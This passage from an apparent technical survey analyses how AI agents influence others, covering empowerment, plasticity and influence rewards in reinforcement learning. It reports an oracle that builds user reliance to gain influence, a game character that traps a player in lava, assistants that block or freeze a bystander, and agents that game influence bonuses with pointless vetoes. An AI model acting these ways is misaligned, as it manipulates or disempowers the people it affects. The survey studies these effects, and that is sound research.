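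Oberman's numerical example has $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and no fading within a session. A reliance-building message in the first round of a fifteen-round session brings gains in the fourteen rounds that follow. Their discounted total is 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message. In a sixteen-round session the total is 0.102. The oracle's best policy therefore builds reliance in a sixteen-round session but never in a fifteen-round one.

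This switch has only a small effect. In a sixteen-round session, the oracle gains more than it gives up only on the first message, so it builds reliance once, to 1%, and the two-message capacity rises to about 0.005 bits. Removing the resets altogether has a large effect, because the same oracle would then build reliance for 64 rounds and reach 47%, for a capacity of about 0.30 bits.

#### How far to trust the model

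Oberman describes the reliance equation as a deliberate caricature. In it, B either follows the advice or carries on as if it had heard nothing. A real person might instead infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who uses messages this way can guarantee at least as much as the model allows, so the model may overstate their loss. It is an open question whether their guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows.

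Reliance in Oberman's model is also a single number, although people trust the same adviser on some subjects and not others. It changes with how engaging the messages are, but not with the quality of the advice. In economic models of strategic communication, the listener's responsiveness follows from beliefs about the speaker, so a listener who detected an attempt at manipulation could stop listening, which B cannot do in Oberman's model. The model also doesn't account for people tiring of frequent warnings and starting to ignore them, in which case a capacity measured at the start would be too high.

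Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model compares B with an unassisted self whose skills never decline, though skills do decline with disuse, and it leaves out any change in what B wants. I find the qualitative point more persuasive than any of the thresholds. If A's messages can alter B's policy, a capacity calculated for a fixed policy describes the channel only while B keeps that policy.

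### Other agents acting on the same target

Agents other than A and B are often involved. Suppose a second supervisor, D, sends B signals at the same time as A. A's channel is then an average over D's actions, so it depends on D's policy just as it depends on B's. Information theorists call a channel with several senders and one receiver a *multiple-access channel*. Capdepuy used such channels to study two agents that act on a shared environment, and pointed out that one agent's policy can change the other's capacity.

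In the clearest of the thesis's examples, the output is the exclusive-or of the two inputs, so B halts if exactly one supervisor vetoes. If D never vetoes, A controls B completely and has a capacity of 1 bit. If D vetoes at random in half of all rounds, A's capacity is zero, and so is D's if A does the same. Neither supervisor's action alone then helps predict what B will do, but the two together determine it, so the pair carries 1 bit that can't be attributed to either one. If the supervisors agree to take turns, with one keeping its action fixed while the other signals, each transmits half a bit per round on average.

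Another of Capdepuy's channels is like the earlier B that needed two matching instructions, except that the instructions now come from two supervisors. A's capacity then depends heavily on D:

| What D does | A's capacity over B |
|---|---|
| Vetoes at random half the time | 0.189 |
| Never vetoes | 0.322 |
| Always does the same as A | 1 |

Only the last row gives A full control. Whether A really has that bit depends on why D does the same. If D follows A, D's loyalty is a source of A's power. If they have only agreed on a plan, the two hold the bit jointly, and A would lose most of it by departing from the plan.

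Capdepuy compared the most that two senders can transmit when they act independently with the most they can transmit when they coordinate. For the B that needs agreement, coordination doubles this maximum from 0.5 to 1 bit, as it did when both instructions came from A. Coordination never more than doubled the maximum in a search through many channels with two binary senders and four possible outputs, but Capdepuy leaves this limit as a conjecture in the thesis. In the channels examined, coordination did not increase the most that the two senders could transmit independently of each other, only what they could transmit as a pair. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, add that under some conditions, agents that organize themselves by maximizing quantities of this kind tend to become coordinated without being told to.

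Competition can have the opposite effect. Capdepuy set up an environment with two agents and two states. In each state, one of the agents had nearly all the control over which state came next. Each agent then chose its policy to maximize its own capacity. The search found only one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent could gain by changing only its own, and it gave each agent about 0.06 bits. Other pairs of policies would have given each about 0.15 bits. Capacity is potential with respect to the agent's own behaviour, but it depends on what the other agents actually do, and two agents that each try to increase their own capacity can both end up with less.

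#### Other agents as noise

Shah and colleagues study an *interference channel*, in which every sender has its own receiver and the signals leak into one another. Each agent tries to control its own future state, and the other agents' actions count as noise. The earlier formula for a push of variance $P$, which arrives multiplied by $f$ against noise of variance $\sigma^2$, gains one term:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{f^2 P}{\sigma^2 + g^2 Q}\right),$$

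where $Q$ is the variance of the other agent's pushes and $g$ is how strongly they arrive. An agent that would have a capacity of 1 bit on its own has only 0.40 bits if another agent's push arrives with the same strength. When the two are equally strong, it never reaches half a bit, however strong they both become.

When agents can push in several directions, each one's best way to spread its effort depends on how the others spread theirs. Shah and colleagues therefore compute the capacities together. They give every agent an initial spread, then let each in turn choose its best response to the others, concentrating on directions where its signal is strong and the interference is weak. They repeat this until no agent's choice changes, at which point the spreads again form a Nash equilibrium.

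This treatment assumes that each of the other agents varies its actions in the way that would maximize its own capacity, whereas in the three treatments at the start of this section the others keep their present policies, cooperate or resist. These actions are hypothetical, and the others may actually be standing still. In the one-dimensional example, an agent next to a strong but motionless neighbour would score 0.40 bits when it really has 1 bit. The model is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the neighbours' behaviour, but measured policies would be better.

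The simulations show how much an agent's capacity can depend on the agents around it. In one, an elastic tendon joins two pendulums, each acting to maximize control over its own angle. A much stronger pendulum tends to reach the upright position and hold the weaker one down. When their strengths are similar, both can stand upright, though each generally has less capacity than a dominant one would. In a simulated flock of 125 agents that steer towards their neighbours' heading, average capacity falls as the flock aligns. When the agents instead act to keep their own capacity high, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

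To measure A's influence over B in this model, we would treat A's push as the signal and B's state as the output. B's own pushes would then be part of the noise, so a strong, unpredictable B would be hard to influence, like the B that tossed a coin whenever it ignored its adviser. The model would not cover a B that watches A and reacts, because all agents in it fix their actions in advance.

### Plasticity

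Since B's responsiveness does so much to determine A's potential influence, it is natural to measure it as a property of B. Abel and colleagues call this property *plasticity*. They define it as the most directed information that an agent's observations could carry into its actions, over a stated set of environments. If B's environment is simply A, so that A's actions are what B observes, the definition becomes

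$$\mathfrak{P}(\pi_B, \Pi) = \max_{\pi_A \in \Pi} I(A^n \to B^n),$$

where $\Pi$ is a set of policies for A. The right-hand side is also A's closed-loop potential influence over B's actions. B's plasticity and A's empowerment are therefore the same number, which is what Abel and colleagues mean by calling one the mirror of the other. They illustrate it with two poker players. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, which gives her more ways to influence Bob and makes Bob more open to influence by her.

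As with empowerment, the choice of $\Pi$ determines whether plasticity is potential or realized. An obedient B has a plasticity of 1 bit per round relative to all possible supervisors, but zero relative to one who never vetoes. A deaf B has zero plasticity relative to any set of supervisors. The strict rule-enforcer is again a problem, because an environment that follows a deterministic rule gives every agent zero plasticity relative to that environment alone.

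Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't have both maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment over the same period. For two agents with two actions each, the information from A to B and from B to A can total at most 1 bit per round. They illustrate the tradeoff with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing, and the mouse can only learn from the light. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it.

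This trade-off holds for a given pair of policies, so it limits realized influence but not potential influence. If A and B each copy the other's last action, either could completely control the other's actions by no longer copying, and the two capacities add up to 2 bits per round. Two agents can therefore each have a lot of potential influence over the other, even though they couldn't both use all of it at once.

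Abel and colleagues suggest that plasticity could instead be measured by how much observations change an agent's policy or internal state, rather than its actions. This version would detect the process that Oberman describes. When B's reliance is zero, nothing A says affects B's current action, so the capacity from A to that action is zero. But A's choice between simply answering and building reliance determines B's reliance in the next round, so the capacity from A to B's policy is 1 bit from the start.

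## Influence over another agent and empowerment

Transfer empowerment, the capacity from A's actions to B's future, is one of three capacities that matter for a pair of agents. A's own empowerment runs from A's actions to A's future, and B's own empowerment runs from B's actions to B's future. If $X$ is what A later senses or becomes, $Y$ is the same for B, and $B_t$ is B's action, then

$$\mathfrak{E}_A(s) = \max_{\omega(a \mid s)} I(A_t; X \mid s), \quad \mathfrak{E}_{A\to B}(s) = \max_{\omega(a \mid s)} I(A_t; Y \mid s), \quad \mathfrak{E}_B(s) = \max_{\omega(b \mid s)} I(B_t; Y \mid s).$$

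Suppose A sits in a sealed office and can veto an obedient B, but never learns what B did. A has 1 bit of influence over B but no empowerment of its own. B has 1 bit of empowerment, because it could halt or proceed whatever A signalled. Both agents get a full bit from the same yes-or-no outcome because A's influence is calculated assuming that B keeps obeying, while B's empowerment is calculated assuming that B could adopt any policy.

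Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource, so that if one agent has all of it, the other has none. This holds for realized influence when A and B choose their actions independently, because the information A's actions carry into an outcome plus the information B's actions carry into it can't exceed the outcome's entropy. Potential influence isn't limited in this way in general, as the example of the obedient B shows.

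### When A can act only through B

Many agents affect their own future mainly through someone else. A dispatcher who never leaves the office can change what happens outside it only by sending drivers out. In such cases, the extent of A's influence over B limits A's own empowerment.

Suppose A's action affects B's state $Y$, and $Y$ in turn affects A's later state $X$, with no other route from the action to $X$. By the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal can't add information about its source, $X$ tells us no more about A's action than $Y$ does. This holds for every distribution over A's actions, including the one that maximizes A's own empowerment, so

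$$\mathfrak{E}_A(s) \le \mathfrak{E}_{A\to B}(s).$$

A dispatcher who can send B to any of eight depots has 3 bits of influence over B. If the dispatcher's only feedback is a light that shows whether B went north or south, the dispatcher's own empowerment is 1 bit. Noisy feedback can also make an agent's empowerment smaller than its influence. A supervisor whose vetoes B obeys 90% of the time has 0.763 bits of influence over B. If the supervisor watches B through a camera that misses one halt in ten, the supervisor sees a halt after only 81% of vetoes, and the supervisor's own empowerment is 0.631 bits.

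*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves a single-agent version for deterministic worlds. In these worlds, an agent's actions affect its later observations only through the state of the world and the settings of its sensors. A fixed rule for turning states into observations can't produce more different observations than there are states.

The bound fails if A's influence on its own future can bypass $Y$. Suppose $Y$ is B's position, and A tells B a password that B later repeats back. The password affects A's future through B's memory without affecting B's position, so A's empowerment can exceed its measured influence over B. To restore the bound, we would have to count B's memory as part of $Y$. The argument also assumes that A chooses its actions in advance, because ordinary mutual information can be misleading when A reacts to B's actions.

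The inequality reverses if A can sense everything about B that $Y$ includes. Any effect on B is then also an effect on what A senses, so A's own empowerment is at least as large as its influence over B. Salge and Polani point out that if a human and a robot both sense the whole world, the human's empowerment equals the human's transfer empowerment over the robot. In their simulations, each agent senses only its own position, so the two quantities can differ. The analyst's choice of sensors for each agent can therefore affect which effects count as influence over B and which count as A's own empowerment.

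### Influence over B's state and over B's options

Two agents can have the same influence over B while posing very different threats to it. Suppose A can move B between two equivalent rooms, each with eight places that B can reach in one move. A determines which room B is in, so A has 1 bit of influence over B's state. But B can reach eight places in either room, so its empowerment is always 3 bits.

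Now suppose B stands in the entrance booth of such a room. The booth is one of the eight places, and a door separates it from the other seven. A can lock or unlock the door, and we count the lock as part of B's state. A again has 1 bit of influence. If the door is unlocked, B can reach all eight places and has 3 bits of empowerment. If it is locked, B can only stay in the booth and has no empowerment.

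| | A moves B between rooms | A controls the door |
|---|---|---|
| A's influence over B's state | 1 | 1 |
| B's empowerment at its highest | 3 | 3 |
| B's empowerment at its lowest | 3 | 0 |

The range between the last two rows measures A's control over B's options, which is hard to infer from A's capacity. With 1,024 equivalent rooms to choose from, A would have 10 bits of influence over B's state but couldn't affect B's empowerment.

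If we recorded only B's position and not the state of the lock, A's influence would depend on what B was trying to do. When B heads for a particular place beyond the door, the lock determines whether B gets there, and A's capacity is 1 bit. When B picks one of the eight places at random, it sometimes picks the booth anyway, and A's capacity falls to 0.723 bits. When B wants to stay in the booth, A has no influence over its position, although A could still shut B in. In all three cases, B's empowerment is 3 bits when the door is unlocked and zero when it is locked.

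B's empowerment depends on what A will do next. If a guard unlocks the door whenever B knocks, B has 3 bits of empowerment even behind a locked door, as long as the horizon is long enough for B to knock and then walk. The guard could stop answering at any time, but a calculation that holds the guard's policy fixed won't reflect that.

Designers of agents meant to help others also have to choose between these quantities. Shah and colleagues define an altruistic agent as one that acts to maximize another agent's empowerment, and note that this differs from maximizing its own ability to influence that agent. In the locked-door example, an altruistic A would unlock the door, but an A that acted only to keep its influence over B would have no reason to, as long as it could still work the lock later.

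### Robots and the three capacities

Salge and Polani proposed using all three capacities to guide a robot that works near people. They wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself. A robot would need a very good understanding of language to apply those laws, since even "harm" is hard to define. Computing the capacities requires only a model of what each agent can do and sense.

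In the letters used here, the human is A and the robot is B, although it is the robot that chooses actions to raise the three capacities:

| Capacity | Behaviour it is meant to produce |
|---|---|
| Human's actions to human's sensors | Protecting the human and staying out of the way |
| Human's actions to robot's sensors | Staying within the human's influence and responding reliably |
| Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Self-preservation |

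To raise a capacity, the robot calculates that capacity in each situation its next action could lead to and takes the action with the highest expected capacity. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent near a cliff. It may choose to stand where it could jump, because that adds an option, but it won't jump if jumping would leave it with fewer options. If its footing is unreliable, it will stay slightly back from the edge.

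In one simulation, a laser blocks the human's path, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being hurt. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in front of the laser, so a robot that maximizes the human's empowerment will clear the path without any instruction about lasers. This happens only when the human is close enough to walk through the gap within the planning horizon. The human's empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them and restricts their movement. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference.

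The robot's own empowerment would often keep it away from people. In the shutdown simulation described earlier, its empowerment is zero inside the shutdown distance. People are also hard to predict, and *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that interacting with an agent whose behaviour can't be predicted accurately lowers one's own empowerment. Agents that maximize empowerment therefore avoid collisions. Salge and Polani also describe a physical robot that followed a person under a hard-coded rule. Its empowerment map kept it away from walls and out of a narrow passage that would have restricted its movement.

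Transfer empowerment is meant to stop the robot from drifting away from the human. It could be measured in either direction, since a robot that stays where it can affect the human will also tend to stay nearby. Salge and Polani prefer to measure it from human to robot, because the opposite direction would reward the robot for taking control away from the human. The robot can also raise the human's influence by responding more reliably, which would help the human learn to direct it with gestures.

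It is less clear how to weigh the three capacities. Ranking them strictly, with the human's empowerment first, would make the other two almost irrelevant, because some action nearly always raises the human's empowerment slightly. Salge and Polani also consider a weighted sum, but ask how to choose the weights without being arbitrary. They conjecture that the other two goals might follow from maximizing the human's empowerment over a long enough horizon, which could settle the trade-off. For example, a robot that looked far enough ahead would preserve itself because a broken robot can't help anyone later. They did not test this. Their simulations cover only a few steps in a simple two-dimensional space, and a robot with a short horizon can't recognize a restriction that benefits the human later on.

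### Helpful and hostile game characters

*Coupled empowerment maximization* puts the weighted sum into practice. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, introduced it for creative software agents. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, then used it to control a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. If the companion is A and the player is B, the rule is

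$$\pi_A(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, w_A\,\mathfrak{E}_A + w_T\,\mathfrak{E}_{A\to B} + w_B\,\mathfrak{E}_B \mid s, a \,\right],$$

where the capacities are those in the states that follow the action, and the weights are 0.2 for the companion's own empowerment, 0.3 for its influence over the player and 0.5 for the player's empowerment. Transfer empowerment here runs from the companion to the human player, the direction that Salge and Polani later advised against.

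In one scenario, an enemy was about to shoot the player. The companion killed the enemy whenever the player's empowerment had a positive weight, because a dead player has no empowerment. In another, the player walked through a narrow corridor. The companion had few possible moves there, so it would have stayed in the room if it had maximized only its own empowerment. With a large enough weight on transfer empowerment, it followed the player. It also tended to stand diagonally from the player, close but out of the player's way.

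When enemies threatened both of them, the companion first dodged its own attacker and let the player take a minor wound. It then killed the player's attacker and finally its own. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

The formula needed two corrections to produce this behaviour. The companion looked only two turns ahead, so it ignored injuries that wouldn't kill the player within that time. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made a character's actions more likely to fail in the model as its health declined, so that any injury immediately reduced its empowerment. The companion also avoided the player's line of fire, because it treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The second correction made the companion trust the player by excluding player actions that were likely to reduce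 the companion's empowerment to zero.

The later master's thesis *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents* had less encouraging results. It recorded 39,240 games on 120 maps, with a search algorithm controlling the player. The player scored lower when the other character used the setting meant to be antagonistic than when it acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. The original companion scenarios were qualitative demonstrations with weights chosen by experiment, so the thesis is better evidence about how the method works in general.

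#### The adversarial version

To make a character hostile, Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the player's empowerment a negative weight. The weights in their 2018 experiments were initially 0.5 for the character's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment. With these weights and a ranged weapon, the character stayed in its own part of the arena and shot the player only when the player entered it. When the researchers reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment and doubled the negative weight on the player's, the character chased the player instead.

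In a study by Guckelsberger and colleagues, a character that could push others shoved the player off a platform into the surrounding lava and blocked the way back. When the character could also heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them just enough to prevent death, leaving them too little health to get back to the platform. A living player gave the character something to control, which raised its own empowerment, while the player had almost no options left. When the character's own empowerment was given less weight, it let the player die.

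This is a more extreme version of the locked-door example. The character kept its influence over the player's state while reducing the player's influence over their own future. A high transfer empowerment would not distinguish this character from a helpful companion that stayed close enough to heal an injured player.

The character didn't need to be near the player to do this. In another level, it could step on floor triggers that fired distant turrets. Its transfer empowerment was highest around whichever trigger controlled a turret aimed at the player, so it moved between the triggers as the player advanced. Its own empowerment didn't indicate which trigger to use.

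### Bystanders who lose empowerment

An agent can also reduce someone's options without any negative weight in its objective. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that help one person (the user) while another (the bystander) shares the space. Both people were simulated, and they walked around a grid towards goals that moved whenever someone reached them. Boxes could block their way, and the assistant could move the boxes.

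The main assistant learned by trial and error to maximize the user's empowerment, and its objective didn't include the bystander's. Yang and colleagues added up each person's empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted, and called the total $J$. The bystander's loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

where the reference assistant could, for example, act at random. A positive value means that the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. In the terms used here, the assistant is A and the bystander is B, and the experiment measures what A's behaviour does to B's empowerment, rather than A's capacity to influence B.

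In one layout, the assistant pushed a box aside to help the user and left it blocking the hallway that the bystander needed. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. In another condition, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on. This is probably because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way.

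Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for disempowerment. Suppose the trained assistant takes 10 more discounted units of actions than the reference assistant that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits each. The bystander loses at least 2 bits from these extra actions. If the assistant's other actions restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander has a net loss of at least 0.5 bits. The theorem mainly adds up gains and losses, so experiments are needed to show how often such trade-offs occur.

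#### How often it happened

Assistants disempowered the bystander in 27–96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the objective and condition. For assistants that maximized the user's empowerment, the rates in the four conditions were 43%, 56%, 31% and 27%. The range of 27–56% that is sometimes quoted is correct only for that objective. Assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49–96% of environments, so replacing the empowerment objective with goal inference didn't protect the bystander.

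These rates are not estimates for real assistants, because the generator placed boxes next to the user at the start so that the user needed help, and the grids were small enough for people to get in each other's way. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues varied the positions of the goal and a key within one layout that had a narrow hallway. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from pushing the box there.

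#### What the experiment measured

Yang and colleagues measure effective empowerment, which depends on the policies in use. Their example is two people locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. They say the person with the key has more effective empowerment, even without choosing to leave. This is true of potential empowerment, but if neither person ever leaves and they otherwise behave alike, their effective empowerment is the same.

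The calculation they used also differs from the definition. From each state, it tries each of the bystander's possible first actions equally often, then moves everyone, including the assistant, at random. It measures how much the first action reveals about the bystander's position a few steps later. Because the actions are random, a bystander doesn't lose empowerment by choosing to stand still. This makes the measure closer to potential empowerment than the definition suggests, although choosing actions uniformly can give a value below the channel capacity.

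The random moves also remove the trained assistant's future behaviour from the calculation, so the result reflects where the assistant has left the boxes and itself, but not how it would respond to the bystander. From the same position, an assistant that always stepped into the bystander's path would score the same as one that moved at random. The experiments are therefore good evidence that assistants can leave bystanders in more restricted surroundings, but they could miss a loss of options caused by the assistant's policy.

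Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by training the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on the 106 variations in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander reached more goals than with the original assistant, but the user reached fewer. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which would be difficult in a crowd.

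## Training agents to raise each kind of influence

The characters in the dungeon games calculated capacities from a model of the game and used them to choose their next move. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward. If that reward includes influence, training changes the policies that influence depends on. Realized influence can rise because A varies its actions more or because B responds to them more. Potential influence in a given state can rise only if B becomes more responsive, although the agents can also move to states where it is higher.

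### Rewarding the influence that A uses

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for affecting what others do. In the letters used here, A's bonus for action $a$ is

$$c(a) = \sum_b p(b \mid a, s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b \mid a, s)}{\sum_{\tilde a} \pi_A(\tilde a \mid s)\, p(b \mid \tilde a, s)}.$$

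The denominator is B's behaviour averaged over everything A might have done instead, so the bonus is large when A's action makes B behave unusually. The bonus averaged over A's policy equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

This bonus equals the score that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives each action, but here A has to take the actions. With an obedient B and a veto rate of 1%, a veto earns A 6.64 bits and silence earns 0.0145 bits. An A that cared only about the bonus would veto more often until it vetoed in half of all rounds, where both actions earn one bit.

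The ordinary task reward counteracts the influence bonus. Suppose each unnecessary veto reduces A's task reward by as much as one bit of influence adds. A's total reward is then highest when it stops the work in a third of all rounds, for no reason except to have an effect. If the designer cuts the weight on influence to a tenth of its original value, the veto rate falls to about 0.1%, but influence falls to 0.011 bits per round, which leaves the bonus almost nothing to reward.

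Variation in A's actions can be useful, however. Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games in which agents gather apples and the group does better if its members cooperate. Groups with the bonus collected more apples in total. In one run, the influencer moved only when it was chasing an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple out of the neighbour's own sight. The influencer's actions were informative because they depended on something useful that the neighbour couldn't see.

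Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent rewarded for influencing another might do so in an uncooperative way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes two agents, A and B, that take turns sending messages. Each is rewarded for how much information the other's reply contains about its message. If A picks one of eight symbols at random and B has a different fixed reply to each, A earns three bits per exchange. B can earn the same on its own turn, and neither has to do anything useful.

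### Rewarding the influence that A could use

Van der Heiden and colleagues object to rewarding realized influence because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either agent's actions. Towards the end of training, the best policy may be to do the same thing every time, and an agent that does so loses the influence bonus. Transfer empowerment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how often A takes each action. A's behaviour can stay as narrow as the task requires, provided B would respond if A did something else.

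Computing this reward requires actions that A doesn't take. The 2022 method of van der Heiden and colleagues draws them from the hypothetical policy $\omega$. A learned model of the environment predicts what B would observe after each one, and B's real policy then chooses a response. Let $q$ be the network that infers A's action from B's response. For one pair of agents in a known state, the quantity that training raises is

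$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid b, s) - \log_2 \omega(a \mid s)\right] \le I_\omega(A_t; B_{t+1} \mid s).$$

The two sides are equal if $q$ gives the true probability of each action given B's response. Otherwise, the left side is smaller by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those $q$ gives, which is never negative. Suppose B obeys 90% of vetoes and $\omega$ vetoes half the time. The mutual information is 0.758 bits. If $q$ gives a veto probability 1 after a halt and 1/2 after "proceed", the estimate is only 0.45 bits. Training $q$ closes that gap, and training $\omega$ brings the mutual information closer to the capacity.

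Neither of these steps changes how much influence A could have. A's potential influence grows when the method also adjusts B's policy to raise $\hat I$, because A can have more influence over a more responsive B. In the earlier comparison between a B that helps A and a B that resists, this training moves B towards the policy that would help A most, while the task reward limits how far B moves.

The two rewards differ in who receives them as well as in what they measure. Jaques and colleagues reward the influencer and leave the listener to learn from the task. In van der Heiden and colleagues' algorithm, each agent receives a bonus for the influence others could have over it. When one agent speaks and another listens, this bonus makes the listener more responsive to the speaker, raising what Abel and colleagues call the listener's plasticity.

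### The speaker–listener experiments

The main test uses a speaker that can't move and a listener that can. Only the speaker knows which landmark is the target, and at every step it broadcasts one symbol from a small set. The listener can move in four directions or wait, and both agents receive a higher reward the closer the listener is to the target.

The 2022 paper has three versions of this task. The simple version has three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker can use one symbol for each landmark. The challenging version has six unmarked landmarks and only five symbols, which favours giving directions over naming places. In the hard version, the listener can't see the landmarks and loses reward for hitting any of six obstacles. The baseline is MADDPG, a standard method in which each agent learns with the help of a network that takes all the agents' observations and actions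 as input. The table gives the results after 10,000 training episodes.

| Bonus | Distance, simple | Distance, challenging | Distance, hard | Obstacle hits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MADDPG) | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment helped in the hard version, where the listener got closer to the target than the baseline did and hit fewer than half as many obstacles. With social influence, the listener hit the fewest obstacles but ended up about twice as far from the target as the others, so it may have avoided obstacles partly by staying away from the target.

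In the simple version, transfer empowerment almost doubled the distance from the target. This seems to conflict with one of the paper's two requirements for the bonus, that it shouldn't harm performance once agents had found good policies. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that any added incentive can interfere with a strategy that is easy to find. The bonus may also reward the wrong distinctions. If two of the three landmarks lie in the same direction, the listener should respond to both of their symbols with the same move. The three symbols then produce only two different moves, so the speaker's capacity is one bit if only that move is counted. A listener that moved differently for each symbol would raise the capacity to 1.58 bits but take a worse route to one of the landmarks.

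In the most direct test of influence, the researchers fixed the speaker's symbol for ten steps and plotted where the listener went. With the baseline, different symbols sent the listener in fairly distinct directions. With transfer empowerment, the speaker had almost perfect control, and one symbol made the listener wait. The baseline listener never learned to wait, which is hard to discover because it is usually a bad choice. Measuring potential influence requires this kind of intervention, but the paper reports the trajectories without giving the capacity in bits.

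### Landmarks and driving

In the earlier experiments, from 2020, van der Heiden and colleagues trained agents for 25,000 episodes. Besides the speaker–listener task, they used one in which three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without being told which to take. An episode succeeded if each agent was close to a different landmark for the last five steps. They tested joint empowerment, the capacity of the whole group's actions, on this task too.

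| Bonus | Target reached, no obstacles | Target reached, obstacles | Landmarks covered | Collisions while covering landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MADDPG) | 92.0% | 40.5% | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Social influence | 88.0% | 31.5% | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Transfer empowerment | 91.1% | 61.1% | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Joint empowerment | not tested | not tested | 95.9% | 13.3% |

Transfer empowerment again outperformed the baseline on the hard version of the speaker–listener task. On the simple version it roughly matched the baseline this time, so its worse performance in the 2022 results may depend on details such as the length of training.

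The landmark results are weaker evidence about one agent's influence over another. Joint empowerment prevented far more collisions than transfer empowerment, but it can do this without any agent responding to another. Agents crowded together have few useful moves, which lowers their joint capacity, so the bonus rewards them for keeping apart.

The driving experiment had three simulated cars share a road and compared MADDPG with joint empowerment, which rewards a group's control over its surroundings. It didn't test transfer empowerment. At junctions, joint empowerment reduced collisions from 12.7% to 5.6% and time off the road from 11.8% to 6.6%. On roads with obstacles, it reduced collisions from 31.9% to 12.4%.

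Both papers were motivated by a concern that agents trained together learn to expect particular behaviour from their partners instead of reacting to what the partners do. The obvious test is to replace a partner after training, or change its policy, and see whether the others still perform well. Neither paper includes this test, and both leave unfamiliar partners to future work. The evidence for robustness is that agents performed well while their partners were still learning. The 2022 learning curves average only three training runs.

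The comparison with social influence in the 2022 paper also involved different training methods. Transfer empowerment was built on MADDPG's centralized training, but the social-influence agents learned separately. The two conditions therefore differed in the quantity rewarded, the agent that received the reward and the training method, and any of these could explain the poor results for social influence.

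### Separating the quantity from the recipient

Later work has mostly rewarded realized influence. *PIMAEX* (2025) generalizes the bonus of Jaques and colleagues and combines it with a reward for exploring unfamiliar states. It counts how much one agent's information changes both another agent's actions and the value that other agent expects from its situation.

Realized influence can also be rewarded on the listener's side. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses the transfer entropy from a partner's past actions to an agent's current action. Raising it makes the agent depend more on its partner, and lowering it makes the agent resist. In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), each agent earns a reward both for influencing the other and for being influenced. The reward compares mutual information over the last 20 short stretches of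 interaction with mutual information over the first 15 of those 20, so the agents earn it by increasing influence, not by keeping up a steady routine.

These designs would allow a cleaner comparison, in which researchers reward the same listener for realized influence in one condition and potential influence in another, using the same training method in both. If the objection about entropy is right, agents rewarded for realized influence should keep varying their actions after they have learned the task, while those rewarded for potential influence should settle into consistent actions but still respond when someone changes the speaker's signal. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

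### Climbing the mountain and coming down

Ji and colleagues provide a clearer contrast for a single agent. In their mountain example, one policy maximizes potential empowerment by treating it as a reward in every state the robot visits:

$$\pi_{\text{pot}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, E_{\text{pot}}(s_t)\right].$$

This policy takes the robot to the summit and keeps it there, while a policy that maximizes effective empowerment sends it back down. Ji and colleagues describe the first as being in control and the second as actively exerting control.

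The same pattern appeared in small grid worlds. In an open five-by-five grid, the potential policy went to the centre and stayed, while the skills learned there spread out to the rest of the grid. In another grid, some areas were open only to an agent carrying a key. The potential policy fetched the key and then returned to the centre, although no task required it to enter the locked areas.

An agent that waits where it has many options can get more reward later. For worlds with finitely many states, Ji and colleagues prove that an agent that learns its task only afterwards and then picks its best skill can expect a reward of at least about half the skills' mutual information in nats. The proof assumes that the possible tasks don't favour any state in advance and that rewards have a particular scale. If the tasks do favour some states, the agent may gain nothing from any of its many options.

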